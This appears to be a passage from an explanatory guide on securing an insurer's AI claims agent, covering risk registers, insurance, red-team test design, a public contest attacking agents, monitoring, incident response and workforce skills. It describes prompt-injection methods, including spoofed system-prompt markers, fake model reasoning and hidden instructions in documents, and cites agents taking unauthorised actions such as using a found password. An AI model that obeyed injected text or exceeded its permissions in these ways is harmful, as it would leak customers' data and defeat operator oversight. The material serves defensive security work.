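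The insurer could run some agents on a second provider's model. This would help during outages if the two providers do not depend on the same cloud, but it would help less against attacks, since an input that fools one model often fools others. The insurer would also have another supplier to check and another model to test. It may get more protection from limits in separate software, such as the cap in the payment system and the address check in the mail server, and from staff who can process urgent claims by hand.

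NIST's guide explains why a company has to assess such risks above the level of a single system. The worst case limits the harm from one isolated risk. When several risks occur at once, or the same one keeps recurring, the combined loss may exceed that limit and may be more than the organisation can bear.

### From the system's register to the enterprise's

A risk register lists risks, with an owner, an estimate and a response for each. IR 8286, a guide by Quinn and colleagues, explains how the entries for individual systems reach executives, who also have to consider other risks such as fires, lawsuits and bad investments. NIST published the revised version in December 2025.

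An entry in the risk register should describe a complete scenario, with a cause, a weakness, the thing affected and the result. For the first threat to the claims agent, the insurer could write: "An outsider's email makes the claims agent, which can write to any address, send customers' records to the outsider, leading to legal claims and lost business." The entry also records the risk's likelihood, impact, priority, owner and status, along with the response and its cost.

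The entries then move up through the company:

1. The claims department records the risk in its system's register.
2. A risk officer combines it with similar risks from other departments and puts them all on the same scale. If one department gives a 20% chance over three years and another gives a chance per year, the first figure has to become about 7% a year before anyone compares them.
3. The officer passes the most important risks up to the enterprise risk register, which covers every kind of risk.
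4. Senior executives select and rank the ones that matter most to the company's objectives. This shorter list is the enterprise risk profile.

Executives state in general terms how much risk they will take, and the managers below them turn this into limits that staff can measure. IR 8286C, a companion guide from NIST, explains in more detail how to combine risk registers.

Colour ratings are a problem in the second step because they cannot be added together, whereas expected losses in dollars can be. Even so, Quinn and colleagues note that enterprise-level ratings are often still high, moderate or low, and harm to customers or reputation is hard to price. An entry can state the expected loss in dollars and describe the other harm in words.

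The register also needs entries for combined risks. Quinn and colleagues describe a company that lists a website outage and a help-desk outage separately, and may need a third entry for both at once. Similarly, the insurer should add an entry for the failure of the model that its ten agents share. No department would write this entry, since each sees only its own agent, so the entry's owner should be someone with authority over all ten.

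### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

Quinn and colleagues give four responses to a risk.

| Response | What it could mean for the claims agent | What the insurer gives up or keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The agent drafts replies but cannot send email | Staff spend time sending every reply |
| Reduce | The mail server limits where the agent's replies can go | $80,000 a year, and an expected loss of $30,000 |
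| Transfer | Another company pays part of the loss under an insurance policy or contract | The premium, the uninsured part, and customers' loss of trust |
| Accept | The agent continues unchanged, and someone monitors the risk | The whole expected loss of $300,000 |

Avoiding the risk also costs money, because staff would have to send the replies by hand. The restriction has a total cost of $110,000, so it would be cheaper if sending the replies took $200,000 of staff time a year. If it took only $60,000, the insurer should remove the agent's email tool.

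Accepting a risk is reasonable when it falls within the limit executives have set, or when every control costs more than it saves. The insurer might accept the $30,000 that remains after the restriction and keep a reserve to pay for outside investigators. ISO/IEC defines acceptance as an informed decision, so a risk that nobody has looked at does not count as accepted. Under ISO/IEC, residual risk can also include risks nobody has identified. The claims agent's real residual risk is larger than $30,000 because that estimate covers only one known threat.

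Responding to one risk can create another. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a stricter login makes an account safer but slows down staff who struggle with it. The outbound restriction might block a reply to a customer who has just changed their email address, so the insurer's staff need a quick way to check and update the file.

### Will insurance pay?

Insurance is most useful against rare, large losses. Suppose the insurer buys a cyber policy from another company, and the policy covers all losses above the first $100,000 of each event. On the earlier figures, with no other control, a $2.05 million leak happens about once in ten years, so the policy would pay out $195,000 a year on average. The seller has to charge more than that to cover its own costs. The buyer would therefore lose money on average, but it wouldn't have to find $2 million in a bad year.

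The outbound restriction should make a large leak much rarer, and the policy should cost less if the insurer takes the restriction into account when setting the premium. It therefore makes sense to reduce the risk first and then insure what is left.

An architect should not assume that a cyber policy covers losses caused by AI. Policies differ, and wording from before the company had agents may not fit what agents do. The questions below are for the seller of the policy, and the answers should be in writing:

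- Does a hijacked agent count as unauthorised access, even though it used its own valid permissions?
- Does cover for payment fraud apply when the criminal deceived an agent, or only when the criminal deceived an employee?
- Does the policy cover an agent's mistake when there was no attacker?
- Does it exclude AI, or set a lower limit for it?
- Is there a limit on losses when a model provider fails and many policyholders claim at once?
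- Which controls did the company promise in its application, and does it still have them?

The fifth question arises because many companies use the same AI models. An insurer can normally rely on only a few of its customers having large losses in the same year. If thousands of them use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week, so a careful insurer has a reason to limit cover for such flaws or charge more for it.

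The last question matters because if a company tells its insurer that a person approves every payment, and later lets the agent pay small claims without approval, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the company's own claim. Whoever changes the agent's permissions should therefore tell the person who manages the insurance policy.

### The mitigation plan

The insurer chooses to restrict where replies can go because it trusts that restriction more than the filter's 90% figure. Its mitigation plan then lists the restriction as a task that someone must complete.

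| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider's email makes the agent send out customers' records |
| Estimate today | $300,000 a year on average, with a 9.5% chance of losing $2 million or more |
| Response | Reduce |
| Action | The mail server rejects any reply from the agent to an address that is not on file for the claim |
| Owner | Head of claims, with the mail engineer responsible for the technical work |
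| Deadline | 31 March 2027. Until then, staff check and send every reply |
| Cost | $80,000 a year |
| Evidence | The server's settings, and a test in which hostile emails try to get records sent to outside addresses |
| Residual risk | About $30,000 a year, accepted in writing by the finance director |
| Reopen the decision if | The provider changes the model; the agent gets a new tool or a new way to send data; hostile emails exceed 400 a year; a test finds a success rate above 2%; records reach an outsider |

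The temporary restriction reduces the insurer's losses until the engineer finishes the work. If the agent ran unchanged during that time, the insurer would lose an average of $22,500 more per month.

The evidence has to show that the control works. A receipt for the software or a completed project form shows only that the insurer bought or installed it. If the test shows that some records still get out, the residual risk is higher than the $30,000 the finance director accepted.

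The events in the last row keep the decision from going out of date between annual reviews. The thresholds of 400 emails and 2% are the upper limits of the insurer's ranges, so crossing either means that its estimate was wrong. Some of these events give a warning before any loss occurs. Quinn and colleagues call such measures key risk indicators and prefer ones that help predict a breach, such as a rise in scanning by outsiders, to records that only show it afterwards. For the claims agent, a sudden increase in replies that the mail server rejects would be a useful indicator, because it would mean that the restriction was working and that someone had learned how to fool the agent.

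## How are controls tested, and what happens when they fail?

The insurer's mitigation plan requires a test in which attackers use hostile emails to try to make the agent send customers' records to outside addresses. Before the test, the insurer has to decide what counts as a success, what the attackers may know and how often they may try, because the same agent can look safe or unsafe depending on these choices.

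### Designing a red-team test

The testers could work from a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent send one customer's record to an address that is not on file for the claim |
| System | A copy of the agent with fake customers and the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions as the live one |
| Attacker's access | An email account and one genuine claim number. Testers see every reply, and one of them also gets the system prompt |
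| Attempts | 300 emails written in advance, then three days in which three testers can adapt their attacks |
| Judge of success | Software that searches everything leaving the system for the fake customers' details. A person decides doubtful cases |
| Retest | After any change to the model, system prompt, tools or permissions |

The goal is narrow so that nobody disputes afterwards whether a rude reply counts as a success. The insurer needs a separate goal for each threat, because emails written to extract records reveal little about split claims.

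For each attempt, the software should record separately whether the agent looked up the wrong customer and whether the details left the system. Suppose 30 emails fool the model and the mail server blocks all 30 replies. If the insurer counted only leaks, it would report no successful attacks and would not know how much it depended on the mail server.

A rule in ordinary software needs a different kind of test. The mail server should reject an unknown address the same way every time, so testers learn little from trying the same route 300 times. They should instead try every route by which data could leave, such as copied recipients, calendar invitations and links to shared files.

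### What a clean result shows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is close to 3/n. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. One success in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The insurer expects 200 hostile emails a year and estimated an annual loss of $300,000 by assuming that 1% of them succeed. If it tested the agent without the outbound restriction and 300 attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be 1%.

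The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble future attacks. Suppose the testers write ten emails and send each one 30 times. If success depends mostly on the wording, they have tried only ten attacks, and the upper bound is about 26%.

An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker uses each reply to improve the next email. The 300th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had stopped most fixed attacks. So for the three days of adaptive testing, the insurer should report how much effort an attack took rather than a success rate. The head of claims would learn more from "Three testers found a working attack on the second afternoon" than from a percentage.

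### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest to attack AI agents, which its organisers called the largest so far. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and a definition of success. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts ruled on appeals that needed closer review.

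The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. They found successful attacks on every model for every type of behaviour they targeted.

These totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports 12.7% because that is the rate per session, and a session could include several attempts. Two attack success rates are directly comparable only if they use the same unit. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The indirect rate is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' messages.

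In one contest scenario, an agent working as a medical clerk could look up any of 100 patients. Its instructions told it never to open anyone's record except the current user's, and contestants had to make it break that rule. A database that refused to return other patients' records would have prevented the violation. Successful attackers often imitated the markers that separate a system prompt from other text and added new rules. Others wrote text that looked like the model's own reasoning, in which it had already approved the request.

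The organisers also tried attacks found on one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. With small changes, one attack worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, so if the insurer runs some agents on a second model, it should choose one from a different developer. Larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

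The contest's success rates don't predict how often attacks on the insurer's agent would succeed, because the models date from early 2025 or before, the tools were simulated, and the contestants were competing for money. The organisers later built a benchmark from 4,700 attacks that had already worked. Most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, which suggests what an attacker with a library of proven attacks could do.

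A smaller contest in September 2025 suggests that several layers of defence help but don't stop everyone. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98% of the contest's 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several steps of defence. Some players may have run out of time.

### Testing again after an update

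When the model's provider releases a new version, the insurer should first try the attacks that worked on the old one, because related models often share weaknesses. It should also try new attacks, since the provider may have trained the new version to resist the old ones. Similarly, the contest's organisers planned to keep their benchmark's leaderboard private so that developers could not tune their models to it.

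Small differences in test results between model versions are weak evidence that one is more secure. Suppose three of 300 attacks worked on the old model and none of 300 worked on the new one. If both models were equally vulnerable, all three successes would fall in the old model's test one time in eight.

### Monitoring after release

Testers can try only the attacks they think of, so the insurer also needs to watch the live system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists records that help detect and investigate incidents. The most useful for the claims agent are these:

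| Record | What it helps the insurer find out |
|---|---|
| Time and session number | The order of events across several systems |
| Identity | Which person or agent took an action |
| The whole prompt, including retrieved documents | Which text could have misled the model |
| The model's raw answer | What it actually produced, since it may answer differently next time |
| Model name and version | Whether a change in behaviour followed an update |
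| Tool calls and their details | Which records the agent opened and what it sent |
| Tokens and response time | Whether someone is copying the model or running up the bill |

The database, mail server and payment system should also keep their own logs, where the agent cannot access them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence. Separate logs are especially important when a vendor runs the agent, because the vendor holds the record of how the agent worked.

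Logs are useful only if someone acts on them, and false alarms can make that difficult. Suppose the claims agent receives 1,000 emails a day, or 365,000 a year, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 3,650 false alarms a year. Even if the detector caught all 200 hostile emails, only about one alarm in 19 would be real. An alarm triggered by what the agent does can be more precise. For example, the insurer could put a fake customer in the database and raise an alarm whenever the agent opens that record, because no genuine claim should need it.

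Monitoring should also detect drift, a change in a system's inputs or behaviour over time. If the agent normally passes 10% of its 1,000 daily emails to staff, the number would usually vary by chance between about 80 and 120. A fall to 60 after a model update would need an explanation. The new model might be handling more claims correctly, or it might be guessing more often when it should pass the email on. Staff could check a sample of the emails it no longer passes on.

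Storing the text costs less than reading the alarms and protecting the records. Privacy is a reason to delete full prompts soon, but investigators may need them months later. TechRadar reported that 72 days passed before anyone noticed that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have fully investigated that incident. The insurer might keep tool calls for a year and full prompts for 90 days, and suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

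NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to collect the open problems of monitoring in its March report, AI 800-4. The report records repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. The software vendor RadarFirst, in *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, says the report also found too little guidance on how often to check a system, where to set risk thresholds and who is accountable. Organisations also lack a standard way to share incidents. The insurer therefore has to set its own alarm thresholds and name the person who responds.

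### An incident from the first alarm to the report

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the third revision of NIST's incident response guide (SP 800-61r3), published in 2025, as a CSF profile for incident response teams. The CSF's Govern, Identify and Protect functions serve as preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Evidence and notification fall under Respond.

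Suppose an update adds a file-sharing feature to the insurer's agent software, and nobody repeats the tests. The agent can now invite any outside address to a shared folder without using the mail server, so the outbound restriction does not apply. An attacker sends an email instructing the agent to copy customers' records into such a folder. The agent opens the fake customer's record along with the real ones, which sets off an alarm.

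Here the agent used its own account and did only what that account allowed, so the security team had no stolen password or unfamiliar program to find, as it might in an ordinary breach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw this as a general problem, because conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. The team has to read the prompt and the tool calls to trace the leak to the email.

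Next, the team has to stop the agent. Disconnecting one computer may not be enough, because an agent can act through several online services. The team should switch off the file-sharing tool, cancel the agent's access keys and close the folder to outsiders. The right steps depend on the system. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends isolating suspect sources if the system retrieves documents, and resetting its memory if it has one.

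The Coalition also recommends making forensic copies before containment. That is sensible before anyone clears a memory or rebuilds an index, but too slow while records are still leaking. Revoking a key does not destroy evidence, so the team can revoke it before making the copies.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that a company that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may shut down much more than it needs to. To avoid this, the insurer should decide in advance what it can switch off separately. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows which parts the company can isolate without stopping its business, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. For example, the insurer could pause outgoing messages while the agent keeps sorting new claims for staff.

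Evidence from a language model is harder to recreate than evidence from most software, because the same prompt may produce a different answer each time. The team should save the original email, the system prompt, the model's settings and its raw answers. For some systems, it should also copy the model's weights. The insurer rents its model, so it can only record the version label and ask the provider to preserve that version.

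Investigators may want to use AI to search thousands of logs, but those logs contain the hostile email, which could mislead the AI. The Coalition suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. A person should also check the main findings against the original records.

Before restoring the service, the insurer should fix the cause by removing the file-sharing tool. It then has to repeat the attack many times to check the repair. The Coalition recommends restoring the service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual, and reviewing both the cause and the response within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The review should cover why the insurer accepted an update without a new test.

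The insurer's reporting duties depend mainly on the data and the jurisdiction, not on the use of AI. A leak of personal data through an agent can fall under the GDPR in the EU or state breach laws in the US, and financial firms in the EU also have duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Several of these rules have short deadlines, so lawyers need to join the response early. The insurer should also report the weakness to the makers of the agent software and the model, after removing customers' details from the evidence.

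### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review sets them out in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisational readiness | Limited access, response drills, and a risk decision by senior leaders before a run starts |
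| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Protection of the monitors | Planted records that reveal an escaped agent, and test attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keeping a record of rejected tool calls, and pausing similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replaying the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Giving victims a timeline and transcripts |

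The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent's uninstructed actions compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on its task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders, so the actions need not involve hacking. The agencies also define a near-miss as a case where no incident happened but one was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk.

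This definition excludes harm from prompt injection because an attacker directed the action, so the leak through the shared folder would be a cybersecurity incident. If the agent had been unable to open a folder and used an administrator's password it found in a log, that would probably be a control incident. The insurer may not know which kind of incident it has until it reads the logs, so it should respond to both in the same way, by stopping the agent and preserving the evidence.

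The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out advanced agents that run with reduced safeguards and are not yet in public use. The practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The insurer has no training runs to protect, but it could adopt the planted records, protected monitors and checks before a restart.

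A critic writing in TechRadar objects that the practices neglect the organisations that such agents harm. By his count, AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. His objection is only partly fair. The agencies do ask operators to notify affected parties and share evidence with them, and a victim can follow SP 800-61r3 because, for the victim, the event is an ordinary attack. He also criticises the agencies for leaving identity records, such as access tokens and permissions granted to outside services, off their list of what to monitor. His company sells security services, but this criticism is reasonable, since the insurer would need those records to trace its own agent.

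### The planned update to SP 800-61

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI, according to IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover events in a model's lifecycle and the evidence investigators need.

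Part B would fill a gap for the claims agent. If the agent promises cover that a policy excludes, much as Air Canada's chatbot promised a fare that the airline's policy didn't allow, a security team might not treat it as an incident, because no attacker is involved and no data leaks. NIST has set no deadline for either part. Meanwhile, the insurer can write its own procedure for wrong answers, assigning people to correct the approved wording, search the logs for other customers who received the same promise, and decide whether to honour it.

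## What skills does the job need, and how can they be shown?

To protect the insurer's claims agent, the architect had to restrict a database account, interpret a test in which no attack succeeded, estimate a loss from uncertain figures and get the finance director to sign for the residual risk. Few people learn all of this in one job. The job needs six groups of skills, and an employer can ask for a piece of work to demonstrate each one.

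| Skill group | A task the architect must be able to do | Knowledge behind it | Work that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Set up the agent so that a deceived model can open only one customer's record | Identity, access rights, networks, logging | A data-flow drawing, and a test copy in which the database refuses a second record |
| Machine-learning literacy | Decide what to test again after the provider updates the model | Training, fine-tuning, retrieval, evaluation | A two-page review of a model card that says which of its figures apply to the claims agent |
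| Adversarial testing | Plan an attack test and report what its result can support | Types of attack, adaptive attackers, basic probability | A test report that another tester can repeat |
| Frameworks and law | Find out which documents bind the company and turn one requirement into a control | The status, version and scope of each document | One requirement traced to a control, its owner and the evidence that it works |
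| Quantitative risk analysis | Choose between two controls when the figures are uncertain | Expected loss, ranges, rare large losses | A spreadsheet that shows which change in the figures would reverse the choice |
| Explaining decisions | Get an executive to accept or refuse a risk, and a supplier to answer a precise question | Who has authority, what the business needs, contract terms | A one-page decision memo, and a list of supplier questions with the replies |

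Real designs are usually confidential, so a candidate can present a design for an invented company or an open-source application. An interviewer can also set an exercise, such as handing over the claims agent's data flow and asking what to change first. In a good answer, the candidate picks one change, names the threats that would remain and explains what staff would lose because of the change. An unordered list of twenty controls would be less convincing.

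ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, lists 22 tasks for holders of its AI security certificate. They include designing security architecture for AI, testing AI systems, assessing their impact and checking suppliers. None mentions estimating losses in money, although several depend on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. An employer that copies the list into a job advertisement should add estimating losses in money.

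The last group of skills, explaining risk to executives and questioning suppliers, is easy to underrate. Telling a finance director that "the risk of prompt injection is high" doesn't give them enough to make a decision. The architect could instead say, "In about one year in ten, this agent could cost us more than $2 million. Restricting its replies would cost $80,000 a year, and customers who have just changed their email address would wait longer." The architect could ask suppliers which version of their product they attacked, how many times, and whether the attackers could adapt. These questions are harder to answer with marketing material than "Is your product secure?", to which a supplier can simply say yes.

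### How much machine learning is enough?

An architect should be able to read an evaluation, judge what fine-tuning or retrieval changes, and question a supplier's claims.

Suppose a supplier says its email filter is 99.5% accurate. If the test contained 995 harmless emails and five hostile ones, a filter that let everything through would have the same score. The architect needs to know what share of the hostile emails the filter caught and what share of the harmless ones it blocked. An architect can work out both figures without knowing how the filter works.

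Fine-tuning and retrieval create different security problems, even when they are used to give a model the same information. If the insurer uses retrieval to help its agent learn from old claims, the claims stay outside the model. Permission checks therefore still work, and staff can remove a claim by deleting it from the store and its index, but planted instructions remain a danger.

If the insurer fine-tunes the model, file permissions can't keep details it has memorised from people who are allowed to question it. Deleting a claim's file doesn't remove those details either, so the insurer might have to retrain the model without that claim. The insurer also has to repeat its attack tests, because fine-tuning can change how the model responds to hostile text.

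Supplier claims are often true but narrower than they sound. "We do not train on your data" does not specify whether the supplier stores the insurer's prompts, for how long, or which of its staff can read them. NIST has drafted templates for describing models and datasets to the public, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. An architect could compare a supplier's documents with these templates and ask about anything missing. The comment period ran until 16 September 2026, so the final templates may differ.

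One useful experiment is to fine-tune a small open model on invented customer records, then try to get the records back out by asking it questions. This teaches more of what the job needs than training a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time), which the job doesn't involve.

Some problems need a specialist. Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* reports that Casey Marks, chief operating officer of ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, expects employers to want both staff with a basic knowledge of AI security and experts in areas such as adversarial machine learning and data pipelines. An architect at a company that trains its own models should have access to such an expert.

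### AI security in the NICE Framework

NIST's NICE Framework, which lists the cybersecurity architect's duties, gives employers and trainers a common vocabulary. It describes work through three kinds of statement. A task is something a person has to get done, knowledge is what the person must understand to do it, and a skill is something the person can do. One task might be to review the claims agent's permissions. This would take knowledge of how access tokens work and skill in spotting permissions the agent does not need.

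The framework groups these statements into work roles and competency areas. A work role, such as cybersecurity architect, starts from tasks and links them to knowledge and skills. A competency area covers a subject, such as AI security, and contains only knowledge and skills. Prebil (2024), a workforce analyst at NIST, calls work roles "work-focused" and competency areas "learner-focused". A trainer can therefore plan a course from the AI security area, but it doesn't list the tasks an employer should expect a new architect to do.

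NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to the AI security area in December 2025. For more than a year before that, the area had only a title and a description. NIST wrote 38 of the 90 statements for this release and took the other 52 from its existing catalogue. This suggests that much of AI security is still ordinary security, although counting statements is a crude measure because one may matter more than ten others.

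The same release changed the focus of the description from defence against attack and misuse, the wording on CISA's page, to understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the most benefit with the least risk. The new wording could describe a careful office worker as well as an architect, so a job description that quotes it needs to add specific tasks.

NIST intends to supply such tasks later. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* sets out NIST's plan to add AI content to existing work roles and create new roles where necessary, covering both the security of AI and the use of AI in security work. NIST's *Change Logs* list no change to the AI security area in version 2.2.0, released in April 2026. That version did add a work role for managing supply-chain risk, with 35 new statements, which may be useful to an architect who has to assess model suppliers.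 For now, an employer can combine the cybersecurity architect's tasks with the knowledge and skills in the AI security area.

### Professional certificates

ISACA offers the Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate. According to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, candidates must already hold either an active CISM, ISACA's general certificate for security managers, or an active CISSP, ISC2's general certificate for security professionals.

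ISC2 is developing an AI security certificate, which had no name as of October. Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026) describes the certificate's planned content and entry requirements. EXIN (2026), a Dutch certification company, launched its AI Security Professional (AISP) certificate in September with no entry requirements.

| | ISACA AAISM | ISC2's planned certificate | EXIN AISP |
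|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | An active CISM or CISSP | Four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's domains; or one of six existing ISC2 certificates | None |
| Subjects | Governance and programme management (31%), risk management (31%), technologies and controls (38%) | AI concepts and security basics; governance and compliance; data, privacy and model security; architecture, engineering and access; operations and incident response; threats, testing and life cycle | How attackers target AI systems, and how to govern their use |
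| Form of exam | 90 questions on a computer, at a test centre or under remote supervision | Trial exam planned for December 2026, with 3,000 volunteers sought | Online or through training providers |
| Availability | Now | Early 2027, if the trial succeeds | Now |

*Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) reports that CompTIA, which certifies many people early in their IT careers, launched SecAI+ on 17 February 2026. The comparison also includes GAIPS, GOAA and GASAE, three certificates from GIAC, the certification body linked to the training company SANS.

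The entry rules emphasize experience in security more than in AI. Under ISC2's rules, an active CISSP replaces the whole experience requirement, so a CISSP holder who has never worked on an AI system could qualify by passing the exam. An engineer with ten years in machine learning and none in cybersecurity could not qualify under ISC2's rules, or under ISACA's until they earned a CISM or CISSP.

An exam's weightings and time limit restrict what it can test. AAISM's section on technologies and controls would account for about 34 of the 90 questions. Architecture and design is one of five topics in that section, so an even split would give it about seven questions. Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, describes the exam as multiple choice and scenario-based, with a limit of two and a half hours. Candidates therefore have an average of 100 seconds per question, which is enough time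 to recognise a sound design but too short to produce one.

A candidate can also study without buying a certificate. EXIN built its exam on the OWASP AI Exchange, a free body of knowledge that has also contributed to ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European standard prEN 18282. ISC2 (2026) has published guidance that maps AI topics to all nine of its existing exams. A recent CISSP may therefore cover more AI than an old one, so an employer should ask when the candidate took the exam.

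### Do certificate holders do better work?

EXIN claims that its certificate "proves" a person can recognise attacks on AI systems and govern how those systems are used. Its announcement does not compare certificate holders with other people, and an exam result alone cannot support so strong a claim.

Marks is more careful about ISC2's exam, describing its trial as a way to gather evidence on whether the exam measures competence in AI security "reliably, fairly and defensibly". A trial can reveal ambiguous questions, or questions that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones, but it can't show that people who pass go on to build safer systems.

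To find that out, researchers could give certificate holders and non-holders the same insecure design, let each group improve it, and have testers attack the results. The groups would need similar experience, because every AAISM holder has already earned another security certificate and would probably outperform the average applicant even if AAISM had taught them nothing. Until employers see such results, they can treat a certificate as evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and main ideas, and use practical work to judge other skills.

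### How much demand is there?

SANS has started a tracker of AI security vacancies. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reports that the tracker lists hundreds of open jobs, from AI governance to coordinating AI tools in security operations centres (SOCs). SANS has a commercial interest in demand for these jobs because it sells training for them. A count of advertisements is also a rough measure of demand, because some employers advertise a job more than once and others retrain existing staff without advertising.

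ISC2 used surveys of a larger sample, about 10,000 volunteers, to plan its new certificate. The volunteers described what the work involves, not how many people employers need. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security may do more of this work than most of their colleagues.

ISC2 would gain from a shortage of security staff, but its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, that it is still unclear how AI will affect the need for them and which skills will matter most. He also said that a bank describes these jobs very differently from a hospital. ISC2's new coalition of employers and other groups hopes to produce guides to writing job descriptions by spring 2027. Until then, applicants will find more suitable vacancies by searching for terms that describe the work, such as "threat modelling" and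 "AI", than by searching for the title "AI security architect".

### From security or from machine learning

Security engineers already know how to restrict accounts, read logs and handle incidents. Much of this carries over, because AI often exploits old weaknesses, as Geller (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*. The main gap is dealing with a component that may behave differently each time. An engineer used to fixing a flaw and closing the ticket has to learn to work with success rates, sample sizes and a weakness that may never go away.

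A good way for an engineer to close this gap is to build a small assistant that answers questions from a folder of documents, plant instructions in one document, and count how often the assistant follows them. The engineer can then change the model and repeat the test.

A machine-learning engineer already understands training, evaluation and statistics, but may be used to improving a model's average performance, whereas an attacker looks for one input that makes the model fail and reuses it. The engineer also has to learn about identity, networks, logging and contracts, which another team may have handled until now. One suitable project is to list everything that the account of a model the engineer already runs can reach, and remove the access it does not need. The engineer could then practise an incident with the security team, including cancelling the account's keys and using the logs to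 work out what the account did.

People from either background may lack experience in estimating losses and explaining them to executives. They can practise by writing a one-page memo that sets out the options for a system they know, then asking a manager outside the technical team to choose one. If the manager can't choose, the memo needs more work. Universities are starting AI security programmes, but Geller reports that these are still less common than courses in ordinary cybersecurity or general AI.

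### Which tasks can AI tools take over?

AI tools can already draft some of the architect's paperwork. NIST's August 2026 draft guide on using generative AI with the Cybersecurity Framework has three example uses, according to Vance:

- reviewing an organisation's policies, strategy and risk governance against the framework's outcomes;
- drafting a current profile from documents and interview notes, with a record of assumptions and missing evidence;
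- drafting a target profile from the organisation's goals, known risks and requirements.

The second use could save the most time, because otherwise someone has to read every document and match it to the outcomes by hand. It also carries the most obvious danger. Suppose the insurer's policy requires staff to review access rights every three months. An AI tool could reasonably mark the outcome on access permissions as achieved, even though the claims agent's account can still open every customer's record. The tool has read only the company's own documents, so a person has to compare its draft with the database's settings.

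The reviewer should check the outcomes the tool marked as achieved, as well as the gaps it found. A false gap will probably annoy someone enough to correct it, but nobody has a reason to complain about a false pass. Suppose the tool marks 80 outcomes as achieved and eight of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If the reviewer finds one, they should check the other 60.

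The tool may also read text from outsiders. If the insurer includes suppliers' documents in the files, one of them could contain a hidden instruction to mark that supplier's controls as satisfactory. The tool should therefore not be able to approve a supplier or change a risk register, and the reviewer should check any important favourable finding against the original document.

For a target profile, the tool can list what similar organisations aim for, but it can't determine how much the insurer is willing to spend or lose. The architect has to check whether each proposed outcome would reduce a risk the company has. The finance director still has to accept the remaining risk, and should be able to question the person who recommends accepting it.
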